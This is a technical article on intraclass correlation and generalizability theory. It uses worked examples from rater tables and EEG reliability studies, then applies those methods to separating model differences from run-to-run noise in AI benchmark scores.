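# Separating model differences from run-to-run noise in AI evaluation scores with intraclass correlation and generalizability theory

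## Reliability, intraclass correlation and generalizability theory

In psychology, reliability is the degree to which a measurement distinguishes between people consistently when it is repeated. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses reliability as the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from differences between people rather than variation within each person, and it usually falls between 0 and 1. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in full in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, extends this approach to measurements with several sources of error. Both methods were developed for human subjects, but the arithmetic applies to anything scored repeatedly, including AI models.

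Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, opens with an imagined case. A team tests ten language models on a reasoning benchmark and reports a ranking. The next day a colleague repeats the evaluation, and the top two models swap places. The models are the same, but the colleague used a slightly different prompt template (the wording and format in which questions are presented), a different random seed, and different annotators for the open-ended answers.

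In measurement theory, the ten models are the *objects of measurement*, the things whose differences count as signal. The prompt template and the annotators are *facets*, conditions of measurement that could have been different. The *items*, the individual benchmark questions or tasks, are also a facet, and they are the same for every model. A *run* is one repeated attempt by one model at one item with every chosen setting unchanged, and a *pass* is one sweep through the whole benchmark, giving one run per item. An *occasion* is a session or date whose circumstances affect all measurements taken in it. The colleague changed the template, the annotators and the occasion together, so nobody can tell from the two rankings alone why the models' ranks changed.

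### Reliability as a share of variance

Classical test theory, the older framework, treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus an error $E$. The true score is the average a person would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Because the error is random and unrelated to the true score, the two variances add:

$$\sigma^2_X=\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_E,\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T+\sigma^2_E}$$

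This ratio is also the correlation between two independent measurements of the same people. Both measurements contain $T$ and their errors are independent, so the covariance between the measurements is $\sigma^2_T$. Dividing this by the variance of the scores gives the ratio. At a reliability of .5, the error variance equals $\sigma^2_T$.

Reliability depends on who takes the test because its numerator is the true-score variance. If the error variance is 1.0 and the true-score variance is 4.0, reliability is .80. In a more uniform group, with a true-score variance of 0.5, the reliability of the same test drops to .33, although the test is just as precise. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who record bodily signals, notes that engineers usually use "reliability" to mean how consistently an instrument measures a physical quantity.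 It also describes a "reliability paradox" in laboratory psychology, in which a task can separate individuals poorly because it produces a robust effect in nearly everyone.

Validity, unlike reliability, concerns whether scores measure what the tester takes them to measure. In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong. Reliability coefficients detect only inconsistency, so they cannot detect an error that is the same in every measurement. But validity requires reliability, because scores that mostly reflect chance cannot be valid measures of anything about the person.

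### The ICC in a small table

In the standard teaching example, from Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), four judges each rate the same six people. The row and column means come from AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation*.

| Person | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
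| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The judges differ greatly in severity, with judge 1 averaging 7.67 and judge 2 averaging 2.50. Yet they largely agree about who is better, and every judge ranks person 5 first or tied for first. Whether these are good measurements depends on whether the user cares about the difference in severity or the agreement in ranking.

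To put numbers on this, write each score as a grand mean, plus an effect of the person ($p$), plus an effect of the column ($c$), plus whatever remains. The remainder mixes two things that a single score per cell cannot separate: a judge's particular liking for one person (the person-by-column interaction) and plain random error. If the effects are uncorrelated, the score variance splits into *variance components*, each due to one source or to one interaction between sources:

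$$\sigma^2_X=\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{pc}$$

In this table the estimated variance components are 2.56 for persons, 5.24 for columns and 1.02 for the remainder. Every version of the ICC has the person component in the numerator, but the versions differ in what they count as error in the denominator. Shrout and Fleiss show how much this choice matters by getting six different values from these 24 numbers.

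| Form | Error in a single score | One score | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way: ICC(1) | $\sigma^2_{c:p}$ | .17 | .44 |
| Two-way, agreement: ICC(A,1) | $\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{pc}$ | .29 | .62 |
| Two-way, consistency: ICC(C,1) | $\sigma^2_{pc}$ | .71 | .91 |

The names in the table follow *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996). Many software packages and papers still use Shrout and Fleiss's names for the single-score versions, which are ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1).

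**Agreement and consistency.** Both two-way forms suit a table in which the same judges rate everybody. The agreement form counts differences in severity as error:

$$\text{ICC(A,1)}=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{pc}}=\frac{2.56}{2.56+5.24+1.02}=.29$$

It fits a user who will compare a score with a fixed threshold, such as a pass mark, because a lenient judge would then let through people whom a severe one would fail. The consistency form leaves severity out:

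$$\text{ICC(C,1)}=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pc}}=\frac{2.56}{2.56+1.02}=.71$$

ICC(C,1) fits a user who only wants the order of the people, or the distances between them, and who has the same judge rate all of them. Adding five points to all of judge 2's scores would change ICC(A,1) but not ICC(C,1).

Some statisticians distrusted the second form, consistency. Shrout and Fleiss report that John Bartko thought it was never an appropriate concept of reliability for raters. They counter with a study in which one judge rates everyone and the researcher correlates the ratings with another variable. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so counting that constant as error would understate how well the ratings serve their purpose. That seems right, provided the same judge or panel rates everyone.

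**The one-way form.** Suppose instead that each person had met four judges of their own, 24 judges in all. A low score might then come from a severe judge or a weak performance, and no analysis could say which. The column component and the remainder merge into one, which the colon in $\sigma^2_{c:p}$ marks as columns *within* persons:

$$\text{ICC(1)}=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{c:p}}$$

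The same formula suits repeats that are interchangeable, where "column 1" records only which measurement came first. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it with a plot that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, in which everyone is measured twice and the second value is plotted against the first. If the error is small compared with the differences between people, the points spread out along the line of equality.

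Applied to the table above, the one-way formula gives .17, which is too low. The same four judges rated all six people, so differences in judge severity add nothing to the spread of the six row means. The formula still subtracts a share of the severity variance, which shrinks the estimated person variance from 2.56 to 1.24. If 24 different judges from the same pool had done the rating, four per person, the expected one-way value would be about .29, the same as agreement. Shrout and Fleiss warn of this underestimate. The mistake is easy to make because the software will compute ICC(1) from any rectangular table.

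**Single and averaged scores.** If the user will work with the mean of $k$ measurements, the error components shrink by a factor of $k$ and the person component stays put:

$$\text{ICC(A,}k)=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+(\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_{pc})/k},\qquad \text{ICC(C,}k)=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_{pc}/k}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula, $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, makes the same conversion directly from the single-score value $\rho$. For the mean of four judges, .71 becomes .91. The higher value is misleading if it is applied to single scores. Shrout and Fleiss cite a study of interpersonal warmth in which the mean of 30 observers had a reliability of .90. That figure was reported correctly, but the study's conclusions were about single observers, whose reliability was below .30. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it describes one score or an average.

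Researchers can use two compatible procedures to choose an ICC form. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, base the choice on the study design and intended use: whether the judges overlap across people, whether the inference is absolute or relative, whether the final score is single or averaged, and whether any ratings are missing. Liljequist and colleagues prefer to compute all three single-score forms first. Under their procedure, if the values are nearly equal, the columns do not differ systematically and ICC(1) is sufficient. If consistency clearly exceeds agreement, the columns do differ, and the researcher should report both values. Comparing the forms reveals a shift between columns, but only the intended use determines whether that shift counts as error. For example, Ziogas, Ruch and colleagues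 (2026), in *Test-retest reliability analysis of resting-state EEG measures*, chose ICC(2,1) for brain recordings from two sessions because they regarded the sessions as samples and were interested in absolute agreement.

### Several named sources of error

An ICC from a single table of persons by columns can name one source of error besides the remainder. In the case of the ten models at least three conditions changed together. Classical theory would put all of them into $E$. Generalizability theory breaks $E$ into parts and attaches a name and a variance to each. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, calls classical theory and the analysis of variance its parents, though he adds that its conceptual framework belongs to neither. (His 2001 book *Generalizability Theory* is the usual modern reference.)

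In this framework, the investigator first decides which conditions of measurement would be acceptable. For example, an examiner of writing might accept any topic from a large stock and any trained rater. An object's *universe score* is the average it would get over all acceptable conditions, which together form the universe. It replaces the true score, and it has a new name because, as Rocha and colleagues stress, one observed score belongs to many possible universes, and its reliability depends on which of them the researcher has in mind. If a second examiner accepts only schoolteachers as raters, the universe is different, and the reliability may be different too, even for the same essays.

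Facets can be crossed or nested, both with one another and with the objects. They are *crossed* when every level of one is paired with every level of the other, as when all raters read all essays. A facet is *nested* in another when each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other, as when each essay topic has its own raters. A crossed design takes more effort, but it separates variance components that a nested design confounds.

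A facet is *random* if its levels stand for a larger set that one wants to generalize to, and *fixed* if only the levels used matter. The choice depends on the intended conclusion and affects the numerical results. It is separate from the choice between agreement and consistency. Shrout and Fleiss had paired random judges with agreement and fixed judges with consistency, and McGraw and Wong later added the two missing combinations. Ten Hove and colleagues find that methodologists still confuse the two questions, and they think almost nobody should treat raters as fixed. In their view, even the justices of the US Supreme Court are a random facet, since the bench changes and other candidates exist. Raters picked because they were nearby are also random, since they stand for others the researcher might have picked.

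The work then has two phases, usually on the same data. A *G-study* (generalizability study) estimates the variance components. A *D-study* (decision study) uses them to predict the reliability of a planned design, which may have different sample sizes or a different structure. Brennan illustrates both with an invented writing test. In the G-study, the person variance is .25, the person-by-topic variance is .15 and the person-by-rater variance is only .04, so changing the topic reorders the writers far more than changing the rater does. For a test with three topics and two raters, the D-study predicts a coefficient of .74 for ranking people. If the examiner treats the three topics as fixed, the prediction rises to .88. The test is the same, but person-by-topic variance now counts as signal instead of error, and the examiner can no longer claim anything about how the same people would write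 on other topics. Fixing every facet would make all error zero by definition, which Brennan rightly calls nonsensical.

### Persons and items: the one-facet model

The simplest design crosses persons with one random facet, the items of a test. Let $X_{pi}$ be the score of person $p$ on item $i$:

$$X_{pi}=\mu+\nu_p+\nu_i+\nu_{pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, $\nu_p$ says how far the person lies above or below it, $\nu_i$ how easy the item is, and $\nu_{pi}$ holds the person-by-item interaction together with random error. The person's universe score is $\mu_p=\mu+\nu_p$. With uncorrelated effects the variance splits as before:

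$$\sigma^2(X_{pi})=\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(i)+\sigma^2(pi)$$

Estimation takes a few lines. Average each person's scores over the $n_i$ items. Everyone has answered the same items, so item easiness shifts all the averages equally, and their variance across persons is $\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(pi)/n_i$. The analysis of variance reports $n_i$ times that quantity, the mean square for persons $MS(p)$. The residual mean square $MS(pi)$ estimates $\sigma^2(pi)$ by itself. Solving for the components, and treating items in the same way with $n_p$ persons, gives the estimators in NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education:

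$$\hat\sigma^2(p)=\frac{MS(p)-MS(pi)}{n_i},\quad \hat\sigma^2(i)=\frac{MS(i)-MS(pi)}{n_p},\quad \hat\sigma^2(pi)=MS(pi)$$

The judges' table can serve as an example if we treat its four columns as items. The mean squares are 11.24 for persons, 32.49 for columns and 1.02 for the residual, so $\hat\sigma^2(p)=(11.24-1.02)/4=2.56$ and $\hat\sigma^2(i)=(32.49-1.02)/6=5.24$. These are the components used in the previous tables.

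**Absolute error.** Now suppose a person's reported score is the mean over $n'_i$ items; the prime marks a number that the planner of the D-study is free to choose. Averaging turns $\nu_i$ into $\nu_I$ and $\nu_{pi}$ into $\nu_{pI}$, each with its variance divided by $n'_i$. Absolute error is the distance between the reported score and the universe score:

$$\Delta_p=X_{pI}-\mu_p=\nu_I+\nu_{pI},\qquad \sigma^2(\Delta)=\frac{\sigma^2(i)+\sigma^2(pi)}{n'_i}$$

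An unusually hard set of items pushes every score down, and a person's absolute score suffers from it fully.

**Relative error.** A person's standing is the distance from the group's average, and the group's average on these items is $\mu_I=\mu+\nu_I$. Relative error is the difference between the observed standing and the true one:

$$\delta_p=(X_{pI}-\mu_I)-(\mu_p-\mu)=\nu_{pI},\qquad \sigma^2(\delta)=\frac{\sigma^2(pi)}{n'_i}$$

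Item easiness drops out because every person's score contains the same $\nu_I$, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Only the interaction and the random error can distort a ranking.

Dividing the universe-score variance by itself plus one of the two errors gives the two coefficients of generalizability theory. The *generalizability coefficient* uses the relative error and the *dependability coefficient* the absolute error:

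$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(\delta)},\qquad \Phi=\frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

The symbol $E\rho^2$ stands for the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. The absolute error includes all of the relative error plus item variance, so $\Phi$ can never exceed $E\rho^2$. For the mean of four columns in the table, $E\rho^2=2.56/(2.56+0.25)=.91$ and $\Phi=2.56/(2.56+1.57)=.62$.

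Those are the values of ICC(C,4) and ICC(A,4), and the match is no accident. Write $c$ for $i$ and $k$ for $n'_i$, and the formula for $E\rho^2$ becomes the formula for the consistency ICC, term by term, as $\Phi$ becomes the agreement ICC. Putting the mean squares back in gives

$$E\rho^2=\frac{MS(p)-MS(pi)}{MS(p)}$$

when the planned test has as many items as the one that supplied the data. This is also Cronbach's alpha, the coefficient that psychologists routinely report for questionnaires. Three literatures have thus given three names to one quantity. They have also given one name to different quantities: Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with item variance in the denominator, which in Brennan's terms is $\Phi$ for a single item. Readers should check the denominator before comparing coefficients across papers.

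The square root of an error variance is a standard error in the units of the score, which is often more useful than the coefficient itself. In the example, relative error has a standard deviation of about 0.50 points for the mean of four columns. The difference between two people includes the error of both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}\times0.50$, or 0.71. If the errors are roughly normal, measurement error alone will produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points only one time in twenty. This threshold is called the *minimum detectable difference*. The gap between persons 1 and 3 is half a point, well below the threshold, while the gap between persons 2 and 5, who scored 3.0 and 7.5, is 4.5 points, well above it.

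All of this assumes that everyone answers the same items. If each person gets a separate set, items are nested within persons, and differences in item difficulty no longer cancel when people are compared. Item variance then enters the relative error $\delta$, which becomes identical to the absolute error $\Delta$, and the expected $E\rho^2$ for four items falls from .91 to .62. For partly overlapping sets, Ten Hove and colleagues write the relative error variance as $q\,\sigma^2(i)+\sigma^2(pi)/n'_i$, where $q$ rises from 0 when everyone shares all items to $1/n'_i$ when nobody shares any. (With unequal numbers of items per person, a harmonic mean replaces $n'_i$.) Sharing items therefore makes rankings considerably more reliable but does not change the error variance of absolute scores.

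If everyone takes the test on a single day, the one-facet model cannot separate a person's ability from the effect of that day on them, however many items the test has. A bad day lowers a person's performance on all the items, which looks the same as lower ability. The estimate of $\sigma^2(p)$ therefore includes the person-by-occasion variance as well as the person variance. Rocha and colleagues call an occasion of this kind a hidden facet, and NCME lists the situation under Brennan's phrase "the problem of one". The coefficient is usually too high as a measure of how well scores would hold up on another day. To separate the two variances, researchers have to measure the same people on at least two days.

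## How EEG research separates person, session and trial

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as small voltages at the scalp. An event-related potential (ERP) is the brain's response to one kind of event, such as a tone or a mistaken key press. Researchers usually average many trials to measure it, because the response to a single event is much smaller than the background activity.

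An ERP score can therefore be misleading because it is based on too few trials or because the person had an untypical day. More trials help only with the first problem. Rocha and colleagues describe a design that measures both sources of error, in which every person completes a series of trials on each of several occasions.

### Three coefficients from one design

Let $X_{pio}$ be the response of person $p$ on trial $i$ of occasion $o$. The model adds one facet to the persons-by-items model:

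$$X_{pio}=\mu+\nu_p+\nu_i+\nu_o+\nu_{io}+\nu_{pi}+\nu_{po}+\nu_{pio}$$

The shared effects $\nu_i$, $\nu_o$ and $\nu_{io}$ are the same for every person, so they cancel when people are ranked, as item easiness does. Only the three interactions with the person can change the ranking. The variance $\sigma^2(pi)$ is large if some people respond unusually strongly to particular trials on every occasion. The variance $\sigma^2(po)$ is large if a person's readings are higher or lower than usual throughout a session, perhaps because they slept badly. Everything else, including the noise in a single reading, goes into $\sigma^2(pio)$.

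If each person's score is the mean over $n'_i$ trials on each of $n'_o$ occasions, the scores vary between people by

$$V=\sigma^2(p)+\frac{\sigma^2(pi)}{n'_i}+\frac{\sigma^2(po)}{n'_o}+\frac{\sigma^2(pio)}{n'_i n'_o}$$

Rocha and colleagues define three generalizability coefficients, all with $V$ as the denominator. They differ in how much of $V$ the researcher counts as signal.

| Coefficient | Would the ranking hold up with... | Signal | Error |
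|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | other trials, same occasions | $\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(po)/n'_o$ | $\sigma^2(pi)/n'_i+\sigma^2(pio)/(n'_i n'_o)$ |
| Stability | same trials, other occasions | $\sigma^2(p)+\sigma^2(pi)/n'_i$ | $\sigma^2(po)/n'_o+\sigma^2(pio)/(n'_i n'_o)$ |
| Equivalence and stability | other trials, other occasions | $\sigma^2(p)$ | all three interactions |

The coefficient of equivalence corresponds to Cronbach's alpha or a split-half correlation, and the coefficient of stability to a test-retest correlation. The combined coefficient has the smallest numerator, so it cannot exceed the other two. Each coefficient also has a dependability version for absolute scores, whose error always includes the trial-by-occasion effect. The error also includes the shared trial effect for equivalence, the shared occasion effect for stability, and both for the combined coefficient.

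These formulas assume that trial 5 is the same trial for everybody, which isn't true in many ERP tasks. Rocha and colleagues use the example of the error-related negativity, a negative voltage that appears when a person makes a mistake. People make their first mistake at different moments, and nothing connects one person's first mistake with another's, or with the same person's first mistake a week later. So $\sigma^2(i)$ and $\sigma^2(pi)$ have no separate meaning, and any variation the trials produce ends up in the residual. The trials are in effect nested within each person's session, which leaves three components: person, person-by-session and trial noise. The stability coefficient and the combined coefficient are then equal, because a new session always brings new trials.

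Treating trials as interchangeable is an approximation. Mathalon, Nicholas and colleagues (2025), in *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*, found that several ERPs shrank during a session, consistent with people getting used to the stimuli. *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length* describes a case where each trial matches one in the other session but trials within a session differ from one another. The two session scores are then not parallel measurements, and their correlation need not equal their reliability.

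### What a single session hides

Consider an invented ERP with a person variance of 4, a person-by-session variance of 2 and a noise variance of 60 per trial. Averaging 30 trials in one session reduces the noise to $60/30=2$, so the scores vary between people by $4+2+2=8$. There are two ways to compute their reliability:

$$\frac{4+2}{8}=.75\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{4}{8}=.50$$

The first value counts the session effect as signal, which suits a researcher who wants to relate the brain response to the person's mood during that session. A researcher who wants to predict who will fall ill next year has to count the session effect as error, which gives .50. *Stability, change, and reliable individual differences in electroencephalography measures* (Lopez, Monachino and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a decision-making game in which players change strategy from one session to the next.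 An EEG measure that tracks the strategy will have low test-retest reliability but can still be informative within a session.

For lasting differences between people, the number of sessions limits what more trials can achieve:

| Design | Session error | Trial error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, 30 trials | 2 | 2 | .50 |
| One session, unlimited trials | 2 | 0 | .67 |
| Two sessions, 15 trials each | 1 | 2 | .57 |
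| Two sessions, 30 trials each | 1 | 1 | .67 |

Splitting the same 30 trials over two days raises reliability from .50 to .57. Two sessions of 30 trials each are as reliable as a single session with unlimited trials.

A researcher with data from only one session cannot tell whether .75 or .50 applies to lasting differences between people. With 30 trials per person, the researcher can estimate the trial noise from the scatter of the trials and subtract it from the variance of the person means, which leaves $8-2=6$. That 6 could be 4 for the person and 2 for the session, or 6 and 0, and the data would fit either split equally well. The occasion is a hidden facet here, and only a second session can separate a person's lasting trait from their passing state. Trial noise and session effects are new in each session, so the correlation between people's first and second session means is $4/8=.50$.

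Besides occasions, Rocha and colleagues name the recording hardware and the task that elicits the response as facets that EEG studies tend to hide, since few studies compare scores across either. Melnik, Legkov and colleagues (2017), in *Systems, Subjects, Sessions*, made hardware a visible facet by testing four EEG systems and comparing the variance across systems with the variance across subjects and repeated sessions. Mathalon and colleagues instead leased identical EEG systems for all 43 sites of their programme, which spans five continents. This removes a source of error from the scores, but the resulting coefficients hold only for that system, not for EEG recordings in general.

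### Reliabilities that EEG studies have measured

As in the invented example, measured reliability is high within a session and lower between sessions, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the measure. Ziogas and colleagues recorded three minutes of resting EEG from adults on two days, then compared the two halves of each recording and the two days. They measured power, the strength of the signal in a frequency band, and microstates, which are patterns of voltage across the scalp that recur for a fraction of a second. Amir, Holbrook and colleagues (2023), in *The psychometric properties and clinical utility of neural measures of reward processing*, had women guess which of two doors hid a small prize and measured the ERP to winning and to losing. Mathalon and colleagues tested people at high risk of psychosis in sessions about two months apart. A smaller control group had similar results.

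| Measure | Study | People | Interval | Within a session | Between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha power (8–14 Hz) | Ziogas and colleagues | 90 | 14 days | .97–.98 | .88 |
| Gamma power (30–75 Hz), relative to total | Ziogas and colleagues | 90 | 14 days | .92–.96 | .64 |
| Share of time in microstate B | Ziogas and colleagues | 90 | 14 days | .85–.92 | .38 |
| ERP to winning money | Amir and colleagues | 187 | 8 weeks | .93 | .79 |
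| Alpha power (8–12 Hz), eyes open | Mathalon and colleagues | 571 | about 2 months | – | .85 |
| ERP to an unexpected tone | Mathalon and colleagues | 571 | about 2 months | – | .78 |
| Gamma power (31–48 Hz), eyes closed | Mathalon and colleagues | 571 | about 2 months | – | .49 |

The microstate row shows most clearly the risk of relying on one session. A researcher with a single recording would have found a reliability of about .9 and had no reason to suspect that the measure was barely stable over the following two weeks.

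Amir and colleagues report enough detail to split the variance of a score into person, session and trial. The ICC of a single winning trial was .32. Each woman contributed about 29 usable winning trials, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives an ICC of .93 for their mean, which matches the within-session value the researchers report. The correlation between the two visits was .79. So roughly 79% of the variance in session scores comes from lasting differences between the women, 14% from the session and 7% from trial noise, which is the only part that extra trials could remove.

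Amir and colleagues also calculated that nine winning trials are enough to reach a reliability of .80, a common threshold in ERP research, within a session. But with nine trials, the noise roughly triples relative to the other two parts, and the same arithmetic gives a predicted reliability of only about .68 across eight weeks. A minimum number of trials calculated from a single session therefore applies only to measurement within that session.

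The number of trials can also create differences between tasks that have equally clean signals. Rocha and colleagues describe a study that measured the error-related negativity in three tasks of 420 trials each. The single-trial ICCs were similar. People made the most mistakes in the flanker task, in which they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours, and therefore supplied the most usable trials. The dependability of their mean scores was .86 in that task, against .77 and .76 in the other two. When the researchers used the same number of trials from every task, the differences were no longer statistically significant. (People also differ in how many mistakes they make and in how noisy their trials are, which a single coefficient for the group averages over.)

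For the between-session values in the table, Ziogas and colleagues used the agreement form of the ICC, and Mathalon and colleagues used the consistency form. In the Mathalon data, the response to rare target sounds and images fell slightly between visits in both groups, and the consistency form does not count this shared fall as error. That suits their purpose of predicting whose illness will progress, but it would not suit a clinic that compared each patient's voltage with a fixed cut-off.

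Real change counts as error in both forms if it differs from person to person. Mathalon and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative, since a person's brain activity can change in two months. The adults studied by Ziogas and colleagues learned Finnish vocabulary between sessions, so their brain activity may have changed too.

Reliability also depends on the interval between sessions. Chang (2025), in *Test‐Retest Reliability of Single Spectral Power and Spectral Power Ratios*, analysed resting recordings from 60 adults who came in twice on one day, about 90 minutes apart, and again a month later. For alpha power at the front of the head, the ICC was .97 within the day and .87 over the month. Both figures describe the average of two sessions. Inverting the Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho_1=\rho_2/(2-\rho_2)$, gives .94 and .77 for a single session, which widens the gap from .10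 to .17. Two recordings on the same day share the previous night's sleep and much else, so a same-day retest counts most of the person's state as trait. Chang tabulates only features with ICCs above .75, so frontal alpha power is among the more reliable ones.

Lopez and colleagues averaged the results of many adult studies of event-related potentials (ERPs). Researchers can score an ERP by its peak, the highest voltage in a time window, or by the mean voltage over that window.

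| Scoring | Within a session | Between sessions (ICC) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak amplitude | .77 (31 values) | .65 (109 values) |
| Mean amplitude | .85 (22 values) | .56 (44 values) |

Mean amplitude has the higher average ICC within a session and the lower one between sessions. The between-session difference is doubtful evidence against mean amplitude, because the two rows come from largely different studies of different ERPs. Eight of the ICCs for mean amplitude come from one group of 20 people who heard emotional voices, and none exceeds .54. The gap mostly disappears where researchers scored the same recordings both ways. In 25 adults tested a month apart, the ICCs for peak and mean amplitude were .77 and .78 for one ERP, .77 and .80 for a second, and .85 and .85 for a third. For a fourth, peak amplitude did better, at .71 against .62. The retest intervals in the review range from 20 minutes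 to more than two years, so the averages of .65 and .56 also do not describe any particular design.

### Strong effects that separate people poorly

Many laboratory tasks measure a difference between two conditions. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when "blue" does. As *Reliability and statistical power* points out, a small sample is enough to demonstrate this effect, but two measurements of it in the same people often correlate weakly. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) gave this combination its name. It proposed that tasks such as the Stroop became popular because nearly everyone shows the effect, and that choosing tasks this way favours those on which people differ little.

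The paradox follows from where the differences between people enter the two calculations. The usual effect size for a difference within persons, $d_z$, is the average effect divided by the standard deviation of the individual effects:

$$d_z=\frac{\text{average effect}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_e}},\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_e}$$

Here $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of people's true effects and $\sigma^2_e$ is the error variance of each person's estimate. A smaller $\sigma^2_p$ makes $d_z$ larger and reliability lower. Suppose two tasks both slow people by 30 milliseconds on average, and each person's slowing is estimated with a standard error of 20 milliseconds in both tasks.

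| Standard deviation of true effects | $d_z$ | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.34 | .20 |
| 30 ms | 0.83 | .69 |

The first task needs fewer people to show the effect, but it is nearly useless for ranking them, even though its measurements are no noisier than those of the second task.

Amir and colleagues found the same pattern in EEG. Winning produced a larger response than losing, by 1.77 microvolts on average, with a $d_z$ of 0.63 and a $t$ statistic above 10. The responses to winning and losing each had a within-session reliability of .93, but the reliability of the difference between them was only .27 by generalizability theory and .38 by classical theory.

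The published variances show why the difference scores are less reliable than the win and loss scores. The win scores have a variance of 40.3 and the loss scores 34.7, but the difference scores have a variance of only 8.0, because women with a large response to winning also tended to have a large response to losing (the correlation is .90). Subtraction therefore removes most of the differences between women, but the noise remains because the winning and losing trials are separate events with independent errors. The noise is about 7% of each original variance, which adds up to 5.3. That leaves 2.7 of the 8.0 for true differences, a reliability of about .34, which is between the two published estimates.

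A low coefficient of this kind limits the uses of the score, though it does not show that the recordings were bad. In a subsample of 126 women, the difference score correlated −.18 with the cognitive symptoms of depression, and the correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement error in a score multiplies its true correlation with another variable by the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of .27, a true correlation of −.35 would appear as about −.18 even if the symptom questionnaire were free of error, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

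*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that low reliability can harm studies that compare groups, contrary to what some researchers have concluded. The mistake is tempting because low variance between people does help when the same people complete both conditions, as the formula for $d_z$ shows. But when a study compares patients with healthy volunteers, the effect is itself a difference between people, and noise in the individual scores widens the spread used to standardize it. The standardized difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability, just as the correlation is. With a reliability of .27, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations would look like 0.26.

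Researchers can redesign a task so that people differ more on it. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with standard tasks altered to push people to process the conflicting information instead of ignoring it. With these changes, a flanker task and a combination of the Stroop task with a similar one each gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials. However, *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* concludes that a stable, trait-like score may require more than one session. More than 250 people completed a battery of tasks over several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but measuring on more than one day affected some tasks more than others.

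## Choosing what stands for person, trial and session in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluator has to choose the object of measurement before calculating anything, whereas an EEG researcher rarely does, because EEG scores are meant to distinguish people. Benchmark results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and either can be the object. If the object is the model, or the larger system built around it, the evaluator is testing whether the benchmark can distinguish systems. If the object is the item, the evaluator is testing whether an item gets a stable score.

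### Items or systems as the object

Different choices can give very different answers. In an invented example, models average 70% on a benchmark of pass/fail items. The variance of a single score is 0.210, of which 0.005 comes from models, 0.090 from items, 0.045 from the model-by-item interaction and 0.070 from runs.

| Object | Score | Signal | Error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item, for one particular model | one run | 0.090 + 0.045 | 0.070 | .66 |
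| Item, for any model of this kind | one run by one model | 0.090 | 0.045 + 0.070 | .44 |
| Model | one run on one item | 0.005 | 0.045 + 0.070 | .04 |
| Model | one pass over 200 items | 0.005 | (0.045 + 0.070)/200 | .90 |

Item variance is the main signal in the first two rows, but it cancels in the last two because every model answers the same items. If a later generation of models scored closer together, with a model variance of 0.0005, the coefficient for a pass over 200 items would fall from .90 to .47, while both item coefficients would not change. A high item coefficient is therefore not evidence that a benchmark can rank models.

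Most published applications have chosen the item, or a text that a model grades, as the object of measurement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) keeps the classical design, with student writers as the objects and AI raters alongside human ones. Kishore's tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data, with learners' written requests as the objects and prompts, models and runs as sources of error. The object is an essay in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a response under judgment in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a rating item paired with a transcript in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), and a task in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, the guide to the aiEvalR software package, uses a "case", meaning the underlying task. None of these designs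 treats differences between models as signal.

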